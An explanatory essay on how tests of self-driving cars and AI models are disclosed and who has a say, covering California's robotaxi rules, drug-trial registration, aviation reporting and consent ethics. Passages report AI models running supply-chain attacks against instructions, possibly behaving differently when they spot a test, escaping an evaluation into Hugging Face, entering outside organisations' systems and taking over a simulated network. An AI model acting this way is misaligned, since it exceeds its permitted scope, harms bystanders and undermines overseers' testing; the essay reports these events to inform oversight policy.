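# Public disclosure of how AI systems and robots are tested, and who takes part in deciding

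## What a testing regime is and who takes part in it

Companies that make self-driving cars, robots and AI models test them before selling them, and usually keep testing afterwards. Governments write rules for some of this testing, run a few tests themselves and leave much of the rest to the companies. Outside evaluators, trade unions and people who share a street or a computer network with a system being tested also take an interest. How much these outsiders learn about the tests and can influence them differs a good deal between cars and AI models. Two tests from late 2026 illustrate the range.

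In November 2026 Uber, the software company Nuro and the carmaker Lucid began testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public streets in four cities south of San Francisco: Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. According to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, the companies had tested with a driver behind the wheel since December 2025 and obtained a permit for driverless testing from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in May. Electrek reports that the permit covers two counties and allows speeds up to 45 mph, day or night. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) reports that Nuro also runs its cars in simulation and on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it stages pedestrians crossing and other drivers failing to give way. The companies plan to open the service to the public in the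 first quarter of 2027.

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the UK government, published the results of a test it calls Zero Energy. Its researchers put OpenAI's models inside a simulated company network, without internet access, and had them try to take it over. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger defences than the one in an earlier exercise and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but GPT-6.2 Astra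 had been on sale for two weeks when the results came out.

A testing regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that determine what a test covers, who runs it, what standard the system has to meet and what follows from the result. In California, the manufacturer runs the test and the state decides where. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the standard that the department adopted in April. Before applying to run a commercial service, a maker of light vehicles must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver (a person on board who can take over) and 50,000 without one. For heavy vehicles, the figure is 500,000 miles per phase. The maker must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Most of the judgement rests on the safety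 case, because the mileage doesn't measure how well a vehicle drives and the DMV's announcement gives no maximum crash rate. If problems arise, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions.

AISI's regime works differently. The government body designs and runs the test, and solving it is cause for alarm rather than grounds for a licence. In response to Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences at once. The model stayed on the market with its safeguards in place, though AISI had switched them off for its test.

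### Why tests leave the laboratory

A simulator contains only the situations that somebody thought of or recorded. Any one strange situation on the road is rare, but there are so many kinds that a fleet that drives far enough will keep meeting new ones. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government departments, recommends testing in conditions that reflect real use and looking for failures the designers did not anticipate.

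For example, in November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones where people were working, according to the department's explanation quoted in Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Engineers can build a mock construction zone on a closed course, but they can't reproduce every arrangement of cones, trucks and workers that road crews will set up.

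AI models are also difficult to test because a model may notice that it is in a test. In September 2026 AISI ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside its instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said the main limitation of the work was that the model might have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation, and said only that the same behaviour was "possible" outside one. At a June 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said more generally that models perform one way in controlled safety assessments and another way once people use them (National Academies, *Human and Organizational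 Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025).

Testing outside the laboratory shifts part of the risk onto bystanders, who are exposed to the system without having chosen to take part. A bystander may be a pedestrian or construction worker on a road, or a whole company on a network. In July 2026 AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. Nuro deliberately puts its cars on public streets, with a permit, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic exposed outsiders by accident. People disagree about whether it is ethical to impose such risks on others without asking them.

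### Who takes part, and what each can see

The developer sees the most, including every run, every failure, and the reasons for choosing one test over another. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing of AI models still happens inside the companies that build them. Outsiders get a summary, often in a document called a system card. Even the developer's information may be incomplete. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that the usual tests, which send a model one prompt and record whether it refuses, may miss how the model behaves as a conversation develops.

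A regulator writes or enforces the rules and sees what companies must report. California's DMV requires manufacturers to report collisions, miles driven, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. A government tester such as AISI produces its own evidence and can get closer access to the system than any customer. It ran the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which the public cannot do. But the developer has to provide the model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. OpenAI does not seem to have ended access permanently, given the Zero Energy results in December.

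Hired auditors check a developer's tests or controls from outside the company, but they see only what the client shows them and what the commission covers. The commission can be narrow. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex, but not for disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that advocates who asked why heard that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems. It also recorded warnings of "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent how a system performs or what risks it carries.

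Independent researchers mostly work with the same products the public can buy. At the workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton said they lack data on real conversations between people and chatbots. He called for access to user logs, with privacy protections, and for legal safe harbours for researchers who test commercial systems.

Users see their own cases but little of what lies behind them. Givens pointed out that this makes it hard for them to know when to override an AI system's recommendation. Bystanders see even less and may not know that a test is under way. A pedestrian in Sunnyvale can notice an empty driver's seat, but the ring of light on the roof of Nuro's car shows the passenger's initials and the pickup status, which are for the rider. Hugging Face, a bystander, disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI later confirmed that its own evaluation was the source.

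### What a regime can publish

Disclosure is the publication of information about testing. It can cover the rules and pass marks, the methods, the results, or incidents, and a regime that publishes one of these may withhold the others.

California publishes its rules, so anyone can look up the 50,000-mile requirement. The DMV did not promise in its announcement, however, that the public will be able to read the safety cases. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models, but it had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company could truthfully announce that it had followed the framework, and outsiders would not know what that involved.

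Test methods can become public without the results. Infobae's report on Nuro's Las Vegas trials, for example, names the situations the company staged but gives no figure for how often the cars handled them badly.

DualChem, a test of how AI models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, is an example of results published without full methods. Scale AI built it with the US government's model-testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half of its 600 questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Scale withholds the questions because models learn widely circulated tests and then score well on them without being any more capable. That is a sound reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to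 check whether the questions are good. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its own assessments, but the article is a repost of another outlet's story, so it deserves some caution.

Finally, the public can learn of incidents without getting the information needed to interpret them. California's online crash dashboard listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 up to 19 November, and Land Line reports that Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of them, about 94%. The count does not show who was at fault, and calculating a crash rate also requires the exposure, which here is the number of miles driven. Waymo's share of the crashes would be unremarkable if it drove 95% of all autonomous miles in the state, but alarming if it drove half of them. The DMV's new rules do require companies to report miles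 travelled.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on something, and that thing is trustworthy if it deserves their reliance. People may trust a car that has an undiscovered fault, or refuse to ride in one that drives better than they do.

Reading about a test can immediately change how a person feels about a system, but it changes the system itself only if somebody acts on the information, such as a regulator who suspends a permit or an engineer who fixes the fault. This is why NTIA values disclosure mainly for its contribution to accountability. NTIA also cites a 2016 paper in which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency, including that it does not necessarily build trust.

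Sometimes a disclosure ought to lower readers' confidence in a particular finding while helping them understand the danger better. AISI reported that a configuration error in Zero Energy had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended, though no login credentials. The result therefore indicates that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold inside it, but leaves open whether they can get in from outside.

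Trustworthiness is also hard to measure as a single quantity. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research told the National Academies workshop that some researchers had given up on it because they had concluded that no universal notion of it exists. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind thought they were still measuring much the same thing and calling it safety. Either way, it is more useful to ask a narrower question, such as whether people should rely on this car at up to 45 mph in these two counties, or on this model with these safeguards on.

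### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Participation means involving people outside the developer and the regulator in decisions about testing. The usual measure of it comes from city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked the ways American authorities involved poor residents in three federal programmes, including urban renewal, by how much power the residents gained. The lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, count as non-participation (University of Waterloo, *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*). The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, amount to citizen power.

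Informing ranks low on the ladder because it gives people no way to reply. Consultation lets them reply but "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account" (*A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, abridged reprint, Connection Newspapers). The table applies the upper six rungs to testing.

| Rung | What outsiders can do | Example in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Read what officials or companies publish | California's crash dashboard |
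| Consultation | Comment before the decision | The public comment process on California's 2026 rules |
| Placation | Advise, while officials keep the decision | Advisory councils of affected groups, which Givens proposed |
| Partnership | Negotiate the decision with those in charge | Frontline workers who help to settle what counts as success before developers build a tool |
| Delegated power, citizen control | Hold most of the votes, or run the process | A hypothetical panel, chosen by lottery (sortition), whose verdict on a test would bind the regulator |

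The partnership example draws on Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, who urged developers at the workshop to involve people that early. He added that frontline workers and community members rarely have real influence over what evaluators measure in current projects.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, and it fits testing less well than it fit urban renewal. She had in mind residents with little power facing officials with a lot, whereas companies can use a public comment process as readily as pedestrians can. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, credits comments from the autonomous vehicle industry for a clearer division of the department's permit applications. The change concerns only paperwork, but it shows consultation working for a party that was already involved in the decisions.

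Local governments are also hard to place on the ladder. Under the new rules, a local emergency official can declare a zone off limits, and companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. This gives local governments real power, but only during the emergency, and it does not let them decide whether a company may test in their town. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials in San Diego were asking for more control in November 2026, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

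The rungs of Arnstein's ladder all describe what the people in charge are willing to grant. The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, instead sued in August 2026 to have California's new testing rules repealed. Days later, the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits under those rules, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

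## Arguments for and against publishing how systems are tested

People who want companies and governments to publish how they test AI systems and robots give at least five reasons. Each reason depends on a different reader using the information in a different way, so a document that helps one reader may be useless to another.

### Reasons to publish

The most familiar argument for publication is that outsiders will find mistakes. Whoever designed a test chose the sample, the pass mark and the way of counting failures, and is poorly placed to notice that one of those choices was wrong. In drug research, for example, a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, but companies have often sent only some of them to medical journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials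 and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the two records for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. For one of them, vilazodone, the FDA had seven trials, and its reviewers judged two positive and five negative. The journals had printed only the two positive ones. Turner and colleagues could see this only because the FDA publishes its reviews, and studying the two printed papers would not have revealed it. To find such mistakes, outsiders therefore need a complete record, including the tests that went badly, and the skill and time to go through it.

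Publication may also improve a company's testing before anyone reads what is published, because a company that expects experts to examine its methods has a reason to fix the weak ones first. In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters in which it refuses to approve a drug, with some passages blacked out to protect intellectual property. According to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, analysts think companies have since become more forthcoming about the FDA's decisions. One of them, Ritu Baral of TD Cowen, said a drugmaker can't easily misrepresent the reasons for a refusal when the letter would contradict it. These are analysts' impressions, and they concern how companies describe decisions, not how carefully they run trials. A company that has to publish whatever it finds may also look less hard for problems. The argument that publication improves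 testing is therefore strongest where a rule sets which tests the company must run.

Publishing failures lets other developers learn from them without repeating them. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, argue that a dangerous road situation is dangerous for any company's car, so a company that keeps one secret makes everyone else's testing riskier than necessary. They describe a car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, that came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. Engineers would be unlikely to think of simulating this, but once the recording is available, any company can add it to its simulator. An engineer at a rival firm needs enough detail to reconstruct the event but doesn't need to know whose car it was. Similarly, after hearing about the configuration mistake that left an Anthropic test environment connected to the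 internet, another laboratory could check its own set-up for the same fault within a day.

A passenger, or a hospital buying software, wants to know how far to rely on a particular system for a particular job. Someone who knows that a self-driving car has passed its tests only in dry weather can take an ordinary taxi when it snows. Disclosure has worked if people rely on the system where it does well and avoid it where it does badly, which may mean they trust it less overall. Surveys and experiments can test whether readers adjust in this way.

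### What a company owes to bystanders

The remaining argument is that a company owes an account of its testing to the people it puts at risk, whether or not disclosure improves anything. Goedicke and colleagues make the case from the ethics of research on human beings. An engineer at Uber once likened the company's self-driving cars to a science experiment, and they take the comparison seriously. They argue that companies are experimenting on everyone their cars pass, and that those people have not agreed to it. The US federal rules for research on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, don't legally apply to most of this testing because the government doesn't fund it. Goedicke and colleagues instead use the three principles behind the rules, which come from a US commission's 1979 Belmont Report, as a moral standard.

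Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. A passenger can give it before getting into a test car, but a company cannot stop every pedestrian and cyclist to ask. Emergency medicine has the same problem with unconscious patients. US rules there allow a study to go ahead if an ethics board approves it, the researchers consult representatives of the local community, and they publish enough afterwards for people to know what happened. Goedicke and colleagues suggest that approval by a public authority can serve a similar purpose for test cars. The authority consents on the community's behalf, which it can do properly only if the company has given it the data.

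Beneficence, the second principle, means limiting harm and making sure that the knowledge gained is worth the risk. Companies violate this principle when they all run the same dangerous tests without telling one another. Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits. Passers-by bear the risk while the company gains the knowledge, and they might not benefit from safer roads for years. Sharing data brings them some of that benefit sooner.

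The argument from justice is the most convincing of the three, though a pedestrian hit by a test car gains little from a database that helps researchers and rival firms. Goedicke and colleagues partly address this by asking companies to share data that a town can use immediately, such as pedestrian counts and street conditions. The argument from consent is weaker. A town that knows everything about a test but can't refuse it hasn't consented to it, and in California the state decides where companies may test. The emergency rules also require researchers to consult people, not just inform them, so the comparison with those rules supports consultation as well as disclosure.

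In their proposal, the amount a company must share rises with the seriousness of the event.

| Event | What the company shares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Enough to show how the car deals with other road users, plus conditions on the road | Close to real time |
| Disengagement (the safety driver takes over) | Enough for another company to reconstruct the situation and try its own software on it | Within one to two weeks |
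| Collision | As much as possible, so that investigators can work out the cause | Within one to two weeks |

This argument applies to fewer cases than the others. It covers the breach at Hugging Face but not AISI's Zero Energy exercise, which put no outsiders at risk. Anyone who wants AISI to publish its methods has to rely on one of the others.

### O'Neill's objection to transparency

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since 2002 that openness is the wrong thing to aim at. In her view, more trust isn't always better. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing she wrote with the banker James Bardrick, gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who swindled trusting investors out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. She argues that people need well-placed trust, which requires judging whether somebody is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Transparency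 only puts material in the public domain, where readers with little time or knowledge often can't find it, understand it or assess it.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust. Family members trust one another without disclosing everything. Publishing more reduces secrecy, but people can still publish lies, and large amounts of unsorted material make it harder to tell who made a claim and whether it is false. People who know that outsiders will read every word may also write evasively, as employers do in bland references.

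Part of her case is weak. She observes that reported trust fell in the same years that institutions became more open, but the two need not be connected. In the same lectures, she also doubts that the polls show much about trust, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want operations. The rest of her argument, that a document nobody can assess gives people no reason to trust its author, doesn't depend on the polls.

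O'Neill does not conclude that institutions should keep quiet. She says people can place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. She also wants institutions to account for themselves to independent people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. In her speech *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she asks whether a system of accountability makes people perform in a more trustworthy way and whether it helps outsiders decide whom to trust. School league tables can fail to do either, because they reward schools for choosing easier exams and count marks in different subjects as equal.

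This still leaves a case for disclosing tests in two parts. The full record goes to people who can examine it, such as a regulator, an auditor or qualified researchers. The public gets a few definite claims that could be proved false. For a self-driving car, these would be how often testers had a pedestrian step out in front of it, how often it failed to stop, who ran the test, who else has checked the figures and whom to ask about them. A company's assurance that it tests rigorously gives outsiders nothing to check. A technical document of several hundred pages isn't much better for most of them, unless someone competent and independent has read it.

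### Reasons to hold details back

A test is a sample of the situations that a system will meet. A developer who knows what is in the sample can improve the system on those situations alone, and the score then no longer predicts how it will do elsewhere. With AI models this can happen without anyone intending to cheat, which is why Scale AI withholds the DualChem questions. O'Neill describes a similar incentive in hospitals, which may respond to pressure to shorten waiting lists by favouring the procedures that shorten them fastest. In road testing the effect could be dangerous. California has required companies to report every disengagement, and a company that wants a low count could keep to easy streets or, worse, leave its safety drivers feeling that they should hesitate before taking the wheel.

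The usual reply is to treat the test questions separately from everything else. A tester can publish the rules, the scoring method, the results and a few sample questions, keep the remaining questions with a body independent of the developer, and release each set once a new one has replaced it. Outsiders can then check whether the questions were any good, though only after people have acted on the scores. The objection also matters less for machines when the test closely resembles the job. A company that trains its cars on a long published list of construction zones ends up with cars that handle many construction zones. And the objection is a reason to withhold questions, not rules, so it can't justify keeping a whole testing framework secret, as the White House has done.

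The case for secrecy is strongest where a test shows how to do harm. A report that explains how evaluators got a model to help with a weapon or a break-in also teaches readers how to do it. Attackers can use even a bare score to choose which model to try first. The publisher cannot take the information back, and an attacker needs only one method that works, while defenders have to block all of them. The harm from one reader building the weapon far outweighs the benefit of informing one more citizen.

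Software engineers have long handled a milder version of this problem by delaying publication. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. Delay works when there is something to repair. If a model contains dangerous chemical knowledge and its developer has already released a copy that anyone can download, waiting 90 days achieves nothing. In that case, it is better for the tester to publish the finding and its seriousness but give the method only to people who need it for defence. Organisations could act on the Zero Energy result without knowing which commands the models had used. Somebody other than the developer should decide what to withhold, because a developer with that power will be tempted to class its embarrassing results as dangerous.

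Companies also regard test data as property. A firm may spend years and a great deal of money driving its cars until they have met enough rare situations. If it must give the recordings to competitors, they get them for free, and every firm has a reason to let others do the driving. US law gives this complaint some support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that takes them may have to pay. In 2002, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette companies to disclose their ingredients.

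Goedicke and colleagues discuss both cases and think that compulsory sharing of test data would survive a legal challenge. They would require records of incidents but not algorithms, and would pool and anonymise the records. Limiting the rule to incidents also excludes most passengers' journeys. They argue that companies testing on public roads have entered a heavily regulated industry and could have expected such a demand. The data also bear directly on a danger created by the testing itself, whereas Massachusetts already allowed the sale of cigarettes and demanded ingredient lists on much broader grounds. This is an advocate's reading of the law, though the California Public Utilities Commission reasoned similarly about trip data in 2016. Goedicke and colleagues concede that testing firms would lose some of their advantage by sharing data. Pooling reduces the loss, since each firm receives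 the other firms' records of rare events in return for its own.

Publishing test records can also make careful companies look worse. If one company logs every near miss and another logs only crashes, the first will look far more dangerous in the newspapers, and its managers will learn to log less. A company that drives more can also look more dangerous, as with Waymo's crash count in California. Pressure of this kind may explain what Goedicke and colleagues found in California's public reports. Many of Waymo's entries gave the cause of a disengagement as "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances", which is too vague to be useful. They suspect that the ease of reading the reports encourages such vagueness, and they suggest that companies might tell a smaller audience more, though they present this as a possibility, not a finding.

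A regulator can remove much of the temptation to disclose less by requiring every company to log the same events and report its mileage, so that a careful company no longer stands out for its candour. Singapore requires every test car to carry a data recorder that stores information in a format approved by its transport ministry. Sweden, by contrast, lets the company decide what is relevant and gives it a year to report an incident.

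### Clinical trial registration

Medical researchers dealt with selective reporting by registering trials in a public database, so that outsiders know a trial exists before they know its results. When researchers register a trial, they state which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. US law also requires the sponsors of most trials beyond the earliest phase to post their results, whatever they are, on the US database, ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is generally one year after the trial's primary completion date (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*).

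Without registration, a researcher can measure many things and report whichever came out well. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit on that outcome. Twelve of the 25 found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not registered the trial.

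That is not proof, because other things also changed around 2000, when registration began. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a change in placebo use as the explanation, since about the same proportion of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they also mention the claim that fewer effective drugs were being developed. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so researchers registered them when they were already under way.

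Turner and colleagues compared journal reports with the FDA's files, a more reliable standard, and found a smaller improvement. Journals reported 11% of the negative trials of older antidepressants in agreement with the FDA's verdict, and 47% of those of newer ones. The journals overstated the drugs' effect by 0.10 standard deviations in the older group and 0.05 in the newer one, for which the effect in the FDA's data was 0.24. Rules on registration and reporting became stricter between the two groups, but there were other changes too, including much larger trials.

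Registration also needs enforcement. The systematic review *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. In April 2026 the FDA announced that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials required to post them, as BioSpace reports, and that it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA said that the missing results are often negative, so the public record shows too many successes. It sent formal noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*. Outside the agency, the website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, tracks overdue results because the FDA doesn't do so publicly.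 The institute can do this because registration makes it visible when a trial's results are missing.

An AI developer may run hundreds of evaluations on a model and describe only a few dozen in its system card, and readers can't know about the rest. A public register would make such omissions visible. Before running a test that will support a safety claim or a decision to release a model, the developer would file the version of the model, what counts as a failure and the pass mark. Later it would post the result or explain why there isn't one. The entry need not contain the questions, so it wouldn't raise the concern that models could be trained for the test, and it would reveal very little that a competitor could use. A company testing cars or robots could register each trial in the same way, with the place, the planned mileage and the result that would end it.

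The comparison with drug trials is limited because a trial takes years, while an AI evaluation may take an hour, and developers repeat many of them daily while they build a model. A register of them all would be too long for anyone to read. But if the register covers only the tests behind public claims, a developer can try a test in private and register it once it knows the result. In medicine, the FDA provides a check on this because it controls permission to sell drugs and so receives all the later-stage trials. An AI register would need a body with similar access, or at least an auditor who can inspect the developer's logs.

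### Confidential reporting in aviation

Registration does little to reveal mistakes known only to the person who made them. US aviation collects reports of such mistakes by disclosing the reports without identifying the people who filed them.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a scheme to collect such reports. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics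 write to NASA about errors and near misses. NASA's analysts can call them back with questions, then remove names and other identifying details and add many of the reports to a public database. The FAA promises not to use the reports against the people who send them, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

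NASA has received well over a million reports. It is hard to say how much the secrecy and the waived penalties each contributed, because they were introduced together. Still, people told NASA what they had been unwilling to tell the FAA. But the database can't show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

Goedicke and colleagues base their proposal on a related FAA programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, in which the non-profit company MITRE collects safety data and passes it on. They want a similar intermediary for test cars, partly so that companies can't decide in their own interest who sees the data. The most useful sources on near misses would be safety drivers, robot technicians and the engineers who run AI evaluations. They see the failures that never turn into crashes, and they may fear their employer more than the regulator.

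Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. So many pilots fly in American airspace that a report of a missed altitude could come from almost any of them. But Waymo's vehicles are involved in nearly all the crashes on California's dashboard, and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Anyone in the industry could guess which company a report came from even with the names removed, and colleagues might well guess which engineer wrote it. The intermediary could wait until it has several similar reports and publish what they have in common, but that would delay the lessons the reports are meant to provide.

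Aviation also does not extend confidentiality to crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them in public and names the airline. A test that harms an outsider should be treated the same way. Hugging Face was entitled to know whose agents had broken into its systems, and a promise of confidentiality to OpenAI's engineers would not have justified withholding that information.

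## Arguments about who should have a say in testing

A pedestrian in Sunnyvale can read everything California publishes about Nuro's cars and still have no say in whether they drive past her house. People who think she should have a say usually give one of four reasons: she has not consented to the test, the test affects her, she knows her street better than Nuro's engineers do, or she will find the decision easier to accept if officials listen to her first. All four reasons apply to her, but only one or two apply to some other people.

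### Consent

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to know its benefits and risks. Laboratory tests and forecasts reduce the uncertainty, but some effects appear only in use, so he regards putting the technology into use as an experiment on society. Building another bridge to a familiar design isn't experimental in this sense. Self-driving cars are among his examples of technologies whose effects are still largely unknown.

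Experiments on people normally require their informed consent, but van de Poel thinks this rule does not work for new technology. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might harm, and asking all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information people need to give informed consent may also not exist yet, because the experiment is meant to produce it. An engineering ethics textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested that a group of people with similar interests and exposure could consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel objects that they leave unclear whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, each member may still have a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that its decision counts as consent.

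In place of individual consent, he proposes four of the 16 conditions in his framework. The people in the experiment must be informed, be able to influence how it is set up, run and stopped, and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it. Other conditions protect participants from the majority. For example, vulnerable people should either stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology.

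California's permit for Nuro comes from an agency of an elected government, so it arguably meets the condition about approval. Withdrawal is harder, because a pedestrian can leave the experiment only by staying off the street. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the same framework to AI at work, where an employee who objects to a system on trial may also have to resign to escape it. People who can't leave have a stronger claim to influence how the test runs.

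The US rules on emergency medical research, which Goedicke and colleagues use as a model for test cars, offer another substitute for consent. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, researchers must tell the community about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the study starts, and an independent committee must monitor the data. However, the rules allow such a study only if it may directly benefit the patients in it, and a pedestrian gets no direct benefit from a test car that passes her. The comparison therefore justifies less testing without consent than it seems to.

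European law requires consent from a narrower group. Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, developers who test high-risk AI systems outside the laboratory need consent from "subjects", meaning people who participate in the test. A bystander doesn't obviously count as a participant. Article 60 also lets subjects withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

Some people reject the demand for consent. Responding to criticism of Uber's road tests, the blogger jefftk (2019) argues in *Experiments and Consent* that medicine and academic research are unusual in requiring it, and that other kinds of organisations constantly run experiments on people without asking. This is true, but it doesn't show that the practice is justified. It does suggest that the seriousness of the possible harm matters more than whether something is called an "experiment". Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for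 Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, use that criterion, applying their proposals only to technologies that pose significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing.

Besides better consent, Millar and Heppner want developers to report harmful events and to keep existing safeguards in place during a test, as researchers in drug trials keep giving patients the standard treatment. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while it tested its own software. A rule against switching off such safeguards would have protected people like her without anyone having to find them and ask for their consent.

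### The all-affected principle

Consent concerns only the people a test puts at risk. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it, including a taxi driver who expects to lose his job to robotaxis but has never seen one. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), the political scientist Robert Dahl called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but almost immediately listed its troubling implications.

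The philosopher Robert Goodin set out a more basic difficulty in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, so nobody can list the voters in advance. Suppose California must choose between Sunnyvale and Fresno as the site of a test. If it picks Sunnyvale, the test affects Sunnyvale's residents, so on the simplest reading only they were entitled to vote. But they might well have voted for Fresno, and then Fresno's residents should have been the voters.

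Goodin's (2011) solution, in *Democratically Binding*, is to include everyone who might be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". California could have considered a test in any of its towns, or a ban, so those included would soon be the whole state and then people far beyond it. He accepts that, ideally, everyone in the world would vote on everything, though he recognises that this may be politically impossible. He also argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake will vote at random and won't change the outcome. Random voting seems unlikely for driverless cars, since people who will never meet one can still have strong opinions about them. Public hearings also have limited time, so speakers with no stake take time from those who have one.

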